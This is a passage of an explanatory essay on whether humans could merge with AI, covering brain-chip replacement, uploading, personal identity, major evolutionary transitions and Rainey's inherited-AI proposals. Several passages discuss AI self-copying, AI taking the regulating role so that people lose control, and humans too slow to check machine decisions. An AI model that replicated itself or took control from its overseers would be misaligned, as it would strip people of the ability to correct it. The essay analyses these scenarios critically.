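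Dave's behaviour would never change, since the chips do whatever the neurons did. Chalmers argues that Dave's consciousness would survive too. Otherwise it would either vanish when one particular chip went in, which seems arbitrary, or fade while Dave still reasoned as well as ever and sincerely insisted that colours looked as bright as before. The philosopher John Searle thought consciousness might well fade in this way. The argument also depends on chips that copy neurons perfectly. Real neurons respond to hormones and other chemicals, and they change shape as they learn, so a device that copied everything they do might have to be very like a neuron.

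Even if consciousness survives, the final mind might not be Dave. Chalmers reasons that it must be, because Dave is the same person each month as he was the month before. But a series of small changes can produce a different person. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons replacing his cells, a few at a time, until the person on the table was a replica of Greta Garbo. Parfit no longer exists at the end, although no single step turns him into Garbo.

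Chalmers's case is stronger because Dave keeps his memories and character throughout. A sceptic can still argue in reverse that if replacing the whole brain in an instant would kill Dave, replacing it over eight years may also kill him, only more slowly.

Faster chips might speed up Dave's thinking, but people would have to change how they think to become far more intelligent in other ways. Dave's survival would not show that people could survive that change.

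### Copying a mind

Uploading would copy a mind by scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer, without joining the person to the machine. If the scan left the brain intact, there would be two minds, which could develop differently. The Nation reports that Altman has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. Émile Torres suggests there that uploads could share memories so freely that they would cease to be distinct individuals. Those former humans would have merged with one another rather than with AI.

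Nobody can yet upload a human. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many. The main obstacles are reading the connections out of the tissue and understanding how they work together. Storage is a smaller problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take at most about 50 terabytes, and that a person could learn less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years.

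Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information that persists as its material changes, like the shape water takes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. On this view, an exact copy should be the same person. But if someone copied Kurzweil while he slept, he would wake up as usual, and killing him would still be a harm even though the copy existed. Kurzweil raises this objection in *The Singularity Is Near* and accepts that the copy would be someone else. Yet he thinks that gradual replacement would preserve him, even though it could end with a machine identical to the copy. Something other than the pattern must then make the difference, perhaps an unbroken connection with the earlier self.

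Chalmers also thinks that if the original Dave survived a scan, the upload would probably be someone new. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the original would make the upload Dave. Chalmers leaves the question open and considers gradual uploading the safest method.

### Who would be left

Parfit believed that survival could matter less than people think. Suppose that surgeons move each half of his brain into a different body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. They cannot both be Parfit, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim to be him than the other. But if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters, rather than identity. This continuity consists of the overlapping memories, intentions and traits that link a person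 to their future self, and it matters regardless of what causes it.

If Parfit was right, uploading could be about as good as survival even if the upload was a different person. The philosopher Mark Johnston replied in 1997 that Parfit had drawn too general a lesson from a strange case, since identity might not matter when a person divides in two but still matter in every ordinary life.

Parfit's view also has an odd result for enhancement. He called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links as a normal person has from one day to the next. Someone who kept all their old memories and intentions could pass this test even if those were a tiny part of a vast new mind, because the test depends only on how much of the old person remains.

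Susan Schneider considers enhancement itself a danger. Even if chips could support consciousness, she warns in a passage that Fortune reprints, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you." People who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. This is a particular problem for Kurzweil, who holds that a person is a pattern, because a large enough change to the pattern should then end the person.

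The best reply to Schneider is that adults differ enormously from the toddlers they once were, yet growing up does not kill a child. Schneider would have to explain which changes are fatal and why. But the comparison with growing up does not show that enhancement is safe, because children change largely through their own experience, whereas a company could add new goals or memories to an enhanced brain overnight. Schneider's argument succeeds as a warning about large, sudden changes, but it does not show that every enhancement would be fatal.

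### How much of the joint system would be human

Some people expect humans to remain essential however capable machines become. *GPT is all you need*, for example, describes a hybrid general intelligence with human minds as "irreplaceable components". If all thinking could be measured in the same units, and the human part stayed the same size while the machine part grew, the human share would shrink.

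| Growth of the machine part | Human share if the machine starts a tenth as large | Human share if the two start equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10-fold | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1,000-fold | 1 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 1,000,000-fold | 0.001 per cent | 0.0001 per cent |

If the machine part doubled every nine months, as quarterly sales of AI computing power have, it would grow a thousandfold in seven and a half years. Kurzweil expects intelligence to expand a millionfold by 2045.

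A human who did only a small share of the thinking in a merger could still have a large share of the control. The hypothalamus, which regulates hunger and thirst, makes up about 0.3 per cent of the brain, yet much of the activity in the rest of the brain is directed at getting food and drink. Musk has similarly described AI as a further layer that would serve the brain as the cortex serves older, more emotional regions. But the cortex cannot survive without the hypothalamus, whereas an AI that works perfectly well without its human partner would not depend on that partner unless its designers built in such a dependence or the law required it.

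The human partner could not check much of what the machine did, either. At 10 bits a second, a person could answer at most 576,000 yes-or-no questions in a 16-hour day. A machine a thousand times as fast could answer that many in less than a minute. The person could set general goals and inspect a few decisions, but if every decision had to wait for approval, the pair would be little faster than the person alone.

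*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) calls a human and an AI with complementary roles a "symbiotic cognitive unit". It suggests measuring how closely the two are coupled, for example by how often the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. A person who almost never disagrees with the AI may be adding very little, but frequent disagreement is a good sign only if the person is often right. A better test is to remove the person and see whether the results get worse.

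Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone ran a version of this test in 2024 by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The same pattern appeared in chess as programs improved. In 2005 two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner seldom improves their play. People may keep an advantage for longer in deciding what they want, since no program can settle that by calculating better.

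Kurzweil would answer that the machine part is human too. He tells Fortune that putting language and purpose into a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". By that definition, a merged system would be entirely human however large its machine part became, but machines that had replaced all people would also count as human.

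## What biologists count as a major evolutionary transition

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 list of major transitions rests on two criteria: a new way of storing and passing on information (the information criterion), and a new whole outside which its parts can no longer reproduce (the individuality criterion). A person and a machine could think together very closely without forming what a biologist would call a new stage of evolution, because a biologist would also ask how the pair passes on information and whether it reproduces as a pair.

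### The 1995 list and its revision

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight transitions, which Saberi (2025) discusses in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* Some of them meet only the information criterion. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (2022), would keep only those that created a new kind of individual. In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015), Szathmáry kept both criteria but revised the list. The table compares their views.

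| Transition on the 1995 list | New kind of individual, according to Okasha? | Szathmáry's 2015 list |
|---|---|---|
| Copying molecules to molecules enclosed in simple cells | Yes | Kept |
| Separate genes to chromosomes | Yes | Part of the origin of simple cells |
| RNA to DNA and proteins, with a genetic code | No | Kept |
| Bacteria-like cells to complex cells | Yes | Kept |
| Asexual to sexual populations | No | Part of the origin of complex cells |
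| Single cells to animals, plants and fungi | Yes | Kept |
| Solitary animals to colonies, such as ant nests | Yes | Kept |
| Primate groups to human societies with language | No | Kept |

Szathmáry also added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, bringing the new list to seven transitions. Plastids descend from bacteria that moved into cells that were already complex.

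Szathmáry stopped counting sex as a separate transition for two reasons. Mating pairs do not become the building blocks of anything larger, and they do not produce new mating pairs, because their offspring are individuals who have to find their own mates. Two partners can therefore need each other to reproduce without forming a higher-level individual.

The information criterion is harder to apply, because almost any evolutionary change affects information. Szathmáry makes it more precise by distinguishing limited from unlimited heredity. A system with limited heredity can pass on only a few types. Heredity is unlimited when the number of possible types is far larger than the number of individuals that will ever exist. For example, a stretch of DNA 100 letters long can have about 10⁶⁰ (4¹⁰⁰) different sequences. Language is also unlimited, because people can keep combining words into new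 sentences.

### Dependence without conflict

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set aside the information criterion and require two conditions. The first is mutual dependence, their term for the loss of independent reproduction. The second is so little conflict between a group's members that biologists can treat the group as a single organism, adapted to leave as many descendants as possible.

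Such a transition begins with cooperation. Once a cooperative group has formed, its members may specialise, coordinate their work through signals and eventually lose the ability to live alone, though many groups never get that far.

| Group | Mutual dependence? | Negligible conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal or plant | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bee colony | Yes | No |
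| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime moulds | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No |

Social aphids have little conflict, but the breeding females can still reproduce without the soldiers that defend them. *Melipona* bees depend entirely on their colony, but 5 to 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, far more than the colony needs. Honeybees avoid much of this conflict because workers destroy each other's eggs.

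To count towards a major transition, dependence has to be between the members of a particular group. West and colleagues point out that a male lion needs a mate, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, but nobody would call them all one organism. By the same reasoning, people's dependence on computers would not by itself make people and computers one individual.

### Bodies from cells

The biologist David Queller called a transition fraternal if it joins relatives, as when single cells evolved into bodies. Multicellular life has arisen more than twenty times, according to Szathmáry, but only plants, animals and fungi developed its most spectacular forms. Before cells specialised, the initial advantage was probably larger size, since a clump of cells may be harder to eat or better at spreading its offspring.

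A body's cells can cooperate so fully because nearly all of them descend from one cell, such as a fertilised egg. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the egg or sperm that does carries genes from the same source. Biologists express this with Hamilton's rule. In the version that West and colleagues use, evolution favours helping if

r(helped) × B > r(own) × C

Here B is the number of extra offspring the helper makes possible, C is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and each r is the helper's relatedness to the corresponding offspring.

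Suppose a helper gives up two offspring so that a relative can have three more, a net gain of one for the group. In a clone, both values of r are 1, so helping also spreads the helper's genes. The same is true if an animal helps its parents raise full siblings, because it is as closely related to them as to its own young. But if the extra offspring are half-siblings, r is 1/4 for them and 1/2 for the helper's own offspring. The benefit is then 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and the loss is 2 × 1/2 = 1, so evolution favours not helping, even though the group would gain.

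When food runs out, separate slime mould cells, which may come from different lineages, gather into a stalk topped with spores. The cells in the stalk die, so a lineage can gain by contributing more spores and fewer stalk cells than the others. West and colleagues note that groups formed this way have never become permanently multicellular.

Cells in a body have lost their independence, and most can no longer found a new body. They have often lost internal parts too. Mature human red blood cells, for example, have no nucleus. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, compares body cells with *Pedinella*, a single-celled organism in plankton that has tentacles, two kinds of flagellum for movement and compartments for digesting food. A skin cell needs none of these, because the body brings it food and moves it around.

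### The complex cell from two microbes

An egalitarian transition joins unlike partners. The standard example is the origin of the complex cell, the kind that makes up all animals, plants and fungi. It arose when a bacterium came to live inside a host from a separate group of simple cells called archaea. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. Biologists still disagree about how the bacterium got inside. Szathmáry thinks the host may already have been able to engulf other cells, but others argue that the host needed the extra energy from mitochondria before it could evolve that ability.

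The host cell and the bacteria that became mitochondria were not relatives, so their interests became aligned through joint reproduction rather than kinship. If mitochondria pass only from a cell to its descendants, they can leave more copies in the long run only by helping the cell multiply. Unlike a skin cell, neither partner can give up reproduction, because neither can make the other from scratch.

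Mitochondria lost their independence along with most of their genes. Human mitochondria have only 37, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. Many of the missing genes moved to the cell's nucleus, which now holds the instructions for nearly all the proteins that mitochondria need. The host lost its independence too. Most complex cells die without mitochondria, though a few parasites have since evolved to live without them.

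Some conflict remains even in this close union. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds but not pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. West and colleagues therefore require only that conflict be low enough to ignore for most purposes.

The complex cell seems to have originated only once, but other unions of unlike partners have happened repeatedly. Szathmáry notes that the amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria about 60 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Rainey classifies a union of people and machines as egalitarian too, so kinship could not hold it together either.

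### Are human societies individuals?

Language clearly meets the information criterion. It gave people a second system of unlimited heredity besides DNA, and it let them discuss who should do what. It is much less clear whether societies with language are also individuals.

Szathmáry concedes that human groups are not individuals the way bodies and beehives are, because they do not stay stable for long enough. He still counts human society as a major transition because people have language, cooperate with non-relatives on a large scale and benefit when their group's customs outcompete those of other groups. He also compares grandmothers, who help raise children after they can no longer have their own, with the sterile workers of an insect colony. The comparison is loose, because grandmothers have already reproduced and most ant workers never do.

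In 2007 the biologist Stephen Stearns suggested that humans might be stalled partway through a transition from individuals to groups, possibly because the boundaries between groups became fuzzy. This would explain why people cooperate so much but still compete within their groups. Okasha warns that the word "stalled" implies that cooperation normally leads to a full transition. A moderate level of cooperation could instead be stable, and humans might not be in transition at all.

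McShea is more doubtful and gives four reasons:

- Human groups are poorly separated. One person can belong to a family, a tennis club, a workplace and a nation, each with different members. Selection cannot easily act on a group that isn't a distinct unit.
- Societies rarely reproduce. They can split or found colonies, but mostly they persist or expand. Selection produces complex adaptations when many offspring vary and compete, as organisms do, and it works far more slowly on a few expanding societies.
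- People's specialisation is weak and reversible. A firefighter can become a pianist, but a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. No human caste specialises in reproduction either, so almost any small mixed group of adults could found a new society.
- People have not lost body parts as cells did. McShea thinks humans are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild.

McShea admits that these judgments are impressionistic and that researchers need to measure things like how often societies reproduce. His argument about lost parts seems weaker than his others, because people could depend on a society for knowledge and tools without any change in their anatomy. Few people today could feed themselves without help. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* (2025) argues on these grounds that human interdependence resembles the union behind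 the complex cell more than it resembles an insect colony. However, people can move to another country and depend on different farmers and doctors there, whereas a mitochondrion cannot normally leave its cell line and join another.

McShea's paper closes a 2023 theme issue of the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B. The editors, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), write in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that they put it last to emphasise how speculative the subject still is. Several other papers in the issue argue for a human transition. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues, 2023) notes that human groups, like bodies, have a division of labour, communication and members whose reproductive success depends on one another.

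In *Human societal development* (2023), Yohay Carmel looks for a transition within the past 12,000 years in which the new individual is a whole society. Carmel uses population size, specialisation and members' inability to live apart from the society as signs of a transition. By these measures, societies went through six steps, from farming settlements to small cities, city-states, kingdoms, empires and perhaps now a single global network.

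Other contributors propose different individuals and much earlier dates. According to the editors' summary, Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán think the new individual emerged more than half a million years ago and consisted of a closed group and its culture. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod instead propose a set of linked traditions. Hunting large animals, for example, requires traditions for making tools, killing the animals and cutting up the meat, and each is of little use without the others.

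Biologists agree that a beehive, like a body, can reproduce as a unit. Those who argue that humans have undergone a transition disagree about whether the new individual is a state, a tribe or a set of customs, and about when it appeared. They may be describing several changes at different times, but the disagreement makes it hard to test whether any one of these is a new unit of selection.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers McShea's point about reproduction the most important. A society's members may come to need one another without the society producing daughter societies that inherit its features. Nejad Kourki also objects that traditions are more like an individual's traits than like individuals. On this view, human history may include major transitions in a broad sense but no transitions in individuality. This view fits the evidence best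 so far. Language changed what people inherit, but people still have children as individuals, and nobody has identified a population of societies that reproduce reliably enough for selection to shape them as it shapes organisms.

### One kind of event or two

If language belongs on the list but human societies are not individuals, the list seems to contain two different kinds of event. Okasha therefore objects that the major transitions are not a natural kind, meaning a group whose members are objectively similar rather than grouped for convenience. If so, biologists could not expect one theory to explain all of them, or assume that what is true of one transition is true of the rest.

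Authors also risk listing whatever seems important to them. *Early evolution without a tree of life* (2011) compares the 1995 list with one by the biochemist Nick Lane, whose ten great inventions of evolution include sight, warm blood, consciousness and death. Okasha's solution is to count only transitions in individuality, with fraternal and egalitarian transitions as two kinds.

Szathmáry replies that having two criteria is "a feature rather than a bug", because new individuals often need new ways of passing on information. When a liver cell divides, it must produce more liver cells, although its DNA is almost the same as a nerve cell's. Bodies therefore need another system of inheritance that records which genes are active. Szathmáry also argues that the genetic code arose when partial codes from different cells merged and could no longer be copied separately. If so, the code's origin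 is more like the union that produced the complex cell than Okasha's list suggests.

This reply gives biologists a good reason to study the two kinds of change together. But it does not show that a new way of passing on information always produces a new individual, and language seems to be a counterexample. Saberi describes a third position, in which Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell treat the transitions as important turning points without expecting them to share a definition.

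A list of transitions in cognition is different again. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, propose five, based on how information flows through nervous systems:

- Decentralised: a network of nerves with no brain, as in hydras.
- Centralised: a brain that directs the body, as in flatworms.
- Recurrent: loops that feed later stages of processing back into earlier ones, as in insects.
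- Laminated: several such loops that work in parallel and interact, as in birds.
- Reflective: a brain that can change its own flow of information to suit a task, as in humans.

Barron and colleagues hold that a transition must change what can evolve afterwards. They warn that lists based on impressive abilities tend to favour whatever makes humans unusual. Their approach could apply to machines, since they note that other information-processing systems also have architectures. But Saberi argues that transitions in cognition and transitions in life are separate categories with different criteria. An AI with a new architecture could therefore qualify as a transition in cognition without any change in reproduction.

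### A checklist for machines and mixed systems

In *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, Clarke (2013) defines a transition in individuality as a change in the level at which natural selection acts on a population. Clarke deliberately leaves open what the population is made of, so the definition doesn't require the parts to be alive.

Nobody could tell immediately whether such a change was a major transition. Szathmáry uses the term "limited transitions" for cases that have the usual features but have not led to a great variety of descendants, and says biologists can distinguish these from major transitions only over time. He does think they could recognise the early signs, which are that units that once reproduced independently join up, achieve more together than apart, and begin to pass on information in a new way.

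To count as a transition in the information sense, a machine or a mixed system of people and machines would have to meet these conditions:

- It stores or passes on heritable information in a new way, and does not merely copy or search existing records faster.
- Later generations of people or machines inherit the information accurately enough for useful changes to accumulate.
- The number of different things it can pass on is practically unlimited.

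To count in the individuality sense, it would have to meet a different set:

- Its parts, or their ancestors, could once reproduce independently.
- The parts can now reproduce only as members of the whole.
- The wholes themselves meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction.
- The parts have little to gain by multiplying at the expense of the whole.

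## Whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual

People and their AI systems do not yet form an evolutionary individual, because people can have children without AI and nothing makes a child's AI system resemble its parents'. In 2023 Rainey argued that one simple rule, requiring parents to give each child a copy of their AI system, could change this. Human–AI pairs would then vary, reproduce and inherit traits, and natural selection could act on them.

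### Scaffolding

Biologists have trouble explaining how groups first came to reproduce. Natural selection usually explains complicated traits, but it cannot act on groups that don't reproduce yet. Rainey's solution is scaffolding, in which the groups' surroundings cause them to reproduce before they can do so on their own.

One of his examples is a pond with reeds. Bacteria need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by attaching to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat becomes too heavy it collapses, and a cell from another mat colonises the empty reed. The distance between reeds keeps the mats separate, so they can differ. Recolonisation serves as reproduction, and each new mat resembles the one its founding cell came from. Mats that last longer found more new mats, so selection favours cells that help their mat survive,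 for example by growing slowly and producing more glue. Eventually the mats may evolve a life cycle of their own and no longer need the reeds.

Rainey's argument about people follows the same steps:

- Each AI system learns from its user, so human–AI pairs come to differ.
- A law requires everyone to have such a system and to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. The AI half of the pair then reproduces whenever the human half does.
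- Some pairs leave more children than others, for instance because their AI gives better advice about health or finding a partner. The children inherit their parents' genes and a copy of the AI.
- Selection on the pairs makes the two halves depend on each other more, until they stay together without the law.

The copying needs no new technology, and parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. Rainey thinks copying from one parent would work best, as with mitochondria, which usually come only from the mother. If both parents passed on mitochondria, the two sets could compete at the child's expense. He also worries that governments or religious groups could tamper with the copies for their own ends.

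Rainey considers a similar scheme for whole groups of people and rejects it. A government could forbid marriage and migration between groups and make the successful groups split in two. But individuals would gain so much by breaking these rules that the groups would never follow them without enforcement. Copying an AI system would demand very little of a parent, so fewer people would resist, but families would still have no reason to continue copying once the law was gone.

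### The experiment with red and green bacteria

Rainey supports the argument with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They used two strains that differed only in whether they made a red or a green fluorescent protein. An even mix of the two looks yellow.

Rogers and McConnell put an even mix into 60 wells of a plastic plate. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others, and used these to start 60 new communities in a fresh plate. In one version they chose the survivors at random, and in the other they kept the 30 communities closest to yellow. They did this for 35 cycles, or 70 days.

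When the researchers chose at random, green cells took over every community because they grew faster. Even a small advantage would add up over time. If the ratio of green to red rose by 10 per cent in each cycle, an even mix would be about 97 per cent green after 35 cycles. When the researchers selected for yellow, the mix of green and red persisted.

The experiment shows that selection among communities can overcome selection among cells, even when the two kinds of cell have no history of living together. It provides much less evidence about heredity. A sample of 100 cells from an even mix will often contain 45 or 55 red cells instead of 50, and the green cells then outgrow the red ones again. The mix survived because the experimenters threw away the worst half of the communities every two days. Rainey predicts that under longer selection the cells would evolve ways to keep the mix even,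 but the experiment did not show this.

The prediction comes from computer simulations. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells, each founded by 15 cells. In every generation they eliminated the 200 communities furthest from an even mix. For the first few dozen generations nearly all the communities were too red, and selection only kept the least red ones. Meanwhile, mutations changed how fast the cells grew and how strongly the two colours competed. By about generation 7,000 the average community had an even mix.

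By then the communities corrected themselves. If R and B are the numbers of red and blue cells, the evolved cells behaved roughly as follows:

- Red stops growing when 0.8R = 1,500.
- Blue stops growing when 0.5R + 0.3B = 1,500.

Both conditions hold when R and B are 1,875, so a community that starts with some cells of each colour ends up evenly mixed. Red cells hold back blue ones, but blue cells no longer affect red ones.

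When Doulcier and colleagues stopped selecting for colour, the communities stayed close to an even mix for more than 200 generations. Rainey takes this as evidence that inheritance can outlast the scaffold. However, the simulation still kept the communities apart and founded each new one with cells from a single parent community. The human counterpart of that procedure is the rule that parents copy their AI system for their child. The simulation therefore shows that partners can evolve to work together while the copying continues, but not that the copying would continue by itself.

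Rainey suggests that future AI might decide for itself how to pass on information. An AI system that copied itself to a child's device would make the law unnecessary. But this assumes that AI already spreads on its own, which is a much bigger change than parents copying files.

The simulation also gives little support to Rainey's expectation that dependence would evolve rapidly. At 25 years per human generation, 7,000 generations would take about 175,000 years, and even the 35 cycles of the bacterial experiment would correspond to nearly 900 years. These figures are not forecasts, because AI systems can change much faster than cells that depend on rare mutations. But human evolution would still be limited by how quickly people reproduce.

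### A single worldwide system

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, imagine a worldwide AI system that does not reproduce, rather than one system per person. It would coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people provided reproduction, energy and bodies. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists as early signs AI's influence on partner choice, careers and access to education, and people's growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

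Selection needs a population. A single worldwide system of people and AI would have no rivals and no offspring, so selection could not act on the system as a whole. People who fitted in with the system might have more children than those who did not, but then people would be the units of selection and the system would be part of their environment.

In a blog post that shares the paper's title, Bownds (2025) describes the idea as a shift from competition between cultures to competition between hybrids of culture and AI. Several such hybrids would at least provide variation, but to be evolutionary individuals they would also have to found new hybrids that resembled them, not just grow by displacing one another.

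### Three routes

Rainey largely accepts this objection in his 2026 paper, in which Rainey distinguishes three routes by which AI and people might come together:

- Persistent AI: companies keep retraining a system, so improvements accumulate, but neither the system nor the human–AI whole reproduces.
- AI lineages: AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with people, much as two microbes formed the complex cell.
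- Inherited AI: an AI system becomes part of a child's development and passes from parent to child, as in the 2023 proposal.

Rainey now thinks persistent AI could help bring about a transition but would not complete one. It would be a borderline case if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. He considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for what he calls an autogenic transition, in which a lineage produces its future partner instead of encountering one that arose outside it.

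Transmissible cancers show that one lineage can give rise to another. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, tumour cells have spread from animal to animal for many generations, and natural selection acts on them as it does on other parasites. But the tumour cells have not joined their hosts to form a larger individual.

In an October 2025 draft of the paper, Rainey gives peroxisomes as a contrasting example. Complex cells build these small compartments from instructions in their own genes and pass them on when they divide. Peroxisomes are now essential, but they have no DNA and no evolutionary interests separate from the cell's. An AI system that reproduces only when parents copy it may be more like a peroxisome than a mitochondrion. In that case, a child with an inherited AI would be a human with an additional inherited trait rather than the result of two lineages merging.

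Rainey replies that the test is whether the pair has its own line of parents and offspring, with differences that selection can act on, regardless of where the parts came from. This position is consistent, but it drops the requirement that the parts once reproduced independently, so many more things could count as a transition.

### Businesses that copy themselves

Rainey's 2026 paper also gives an example without inherited devices, crediting ideas from Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt notes that firms rarely reproduce because it is expensive to train people and rebuild an organisation elsewhere. If AI agents held a firm's knowledge and routines, the firm could copy the agents and hire new people for the remaining jobs. The new firm would resemble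 its parent, and firms that earned more could afford more offspring.

These firms could reproduce within months rather than over human generations. They are also more plausible units of selection than families with inherited AI, because firms compete intensely and their profits directly affect how many copies they can pay for.

However, the people in such a firm would not have joined its lineage. They could resign, work for a competitor and have children who never worked there, whereas a cell in a body cannot leave and reproduce elsewhere. Rainey expects the firms to hire, train and keep people who comply with the AI's decisions. Hiring changes who works at a firm, but it does not by itself affect which people have more children. A population of firms that use human labour could therefore evolve without humans and AI merging in the biological sense.

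Restaurant chains copy themselves without AI by opening branches that follow a manual and hiring local staff. But head office usually decides where to open them, and a successful branch does not found branches of its own. Firms run by AI agents would be closer to an evolving population if each copy could improve its routines and pass the improvements to the copies it founded.

### The mitochondrion's fate

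Rainey warns that if selection came to act on humans and AI as a single unit, people might not control that unit. In the complex cell, one of the two original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the subordinate mitochondrion. Selection on the combined unit favours whatever arrangement leaves the most descendants, regardless of which partner started the association. AI could therefore end up in the regulating role, like the nucleus, even though people built it.

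The comparison is imperfect because an AI system cannot take over human genes the way the cell nucleus took over many mitochondrial genes. But it could take over knowledge. If people stopped learning medicine or farming because AI did the work, they could become unable to live without it within a generation or two. This dependence would not require natural selection or the formation of a new evolutionary individual. The risk of losing control is therefore easier to establish than the evolutionary transition from which Rainey derives it.

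### How much a child would inherit

One problem with the idea of inherited AI is that a human generation lasts about 25 years, while companies update their AI software every few weeks or months and send the changes to everyone. Suppose that 80 per cent of a personal AI system survives each year's updates. If a child receives a copy at birth and becomes a parent at 25, only 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, of the original copy would be left to pass on.

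| Share that survives each year | Left after one generation | Left after two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 7 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 28 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 78 per cent | 61 per cent |

For comparison, a child has about 70 new mutations among some six billion letters of DNA.

Poor inheritance weakens selection. In a simple model, the change in a trait from one generation to the next is

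change = h × S

Here S is how far the parents' average, weighted by their number of children, lies above the average of their whole generation, and h is the share of a parent's difference from the generation's average that the child inherits. Suppose people with more useful AI systems have more children, so that S is 10 points on some scale of usefulness. If h is 0.004, selection improves the next generation's systems by only 0.04 points, while a company could raise everyone's score by 10 points with one update.

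Updates from a central source also remove variation. If everyone receives the same new software, a child's system will resemble a stranger's as closely as it resembles a parent's. Rainey recognises the same problem with the microbes that live in and on people, because people pick up some of them after birth from sources other than their mothers, much as they would receive software updates. He writes that a person and their microbes would be a unit of selection if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up none later.

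Rainey could answer that children need not inherit the software itself. A company could replace the underlying AI model but keep a family's stored memories, preferences and instructions, just as people keep their photos and contacts when they change phones. If 99 per cent of this material survived each year, most of it would last a generation. This answer works for storage, but memories and preferences that suit a thirty-year-old would be of little use to a small child, whose own experiences would soon replace them. Values and habits would probably last longest, and parents can already pass those on without AI.

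Alternatively, the law could forbid updates from outside the family. That would protect inheritance, but families would have to do without better AI, so they would have a strong reason to break the law.

### Whether AI affects how many children people have

Rainey argues that mobile devices already influence health, travel, purchases and the choice of a partner, and therefore affect reproductive success. That is probably true, but selection on human–AI pairs requires that differences between AI systems affect how many children people have, and that the children inherit those differences. Rainey offers no measurements of either. A simple comparison of users and non-users would not be enough, because education, income and religion affect both technology use and family size.

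Selection would deepen dependence on AI only if people who depended on it more had more children. People who came to prefer AI companions to human partners would probably have fewer. Under the same copying law, selection would then favour families that relied on AI less, the opposite of what Rainey expects.

Even a favourable effect would work slowly. If highly dependent pairs had 10 per cent more children than others and inheritance were perfect, their share of the population would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. With 50 per cent more children, it would take about 280 years. A government could speed this up by restricting who could have children, but it would then be doing the selecting itself, as the experimenters did with the bacteria.

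People can also come to need technology for reproduction without forming a new individual with it. Some men are infertile because part of their Y chromosome is missing. Doctors can help some of them have children by injecting a single sperm into an egg, but any sons inherit the deletion and may need the same treatment. A son can go to any competent clinic, so he and his father's clinic do not share a reproductive fate. Likewise, a person who could use any AI system would not share a reproductive fate with a particular one.

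### Hammers, languages and religions

One objection to Rainey is that people have always depended on tools. In 2023 he accepted that hammers resemble AI in several ways, since their designs change over time and can affect people's survival. But he thought AI was different because it learns from its user and responds immediately, which would let people and AI adapt to each other quickly.

Rainey's 2025 draft calls the 2023 example "naive" and gives another reason for excluding hammers and ploughs: they "must be remade each generation". The published version instead says that tools can outlast their makers but typically remain part of the environment, whereas inherited AI would be part of a child's development.

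Neither of these later reasons is entirely convincing. A father can leave his hammer to his son, but a parent's AI system will usually need new hardware. A child who grows up with a parent's AI also grows up with the parent's books, so it is hard to say which of the two belongs to the environment.

A better reason to exclude hammers is that they store almost nothing about their users, so one family's hammer is much like another's. Better designs also spread through shops rather than from parent to child. Better AI likewise spreads mainly through companies, so most AI systems today don't qualify either.

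Language is a harder case because nearly every child acquires one, usually from their parents, and human society could not function without it. Rainey still does not count people and their language as a new individual because, he writes in the 2025 draft, language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of humans. It isn't clear that an AI system would have separate interests either if it could reproduce only when parents copied it.

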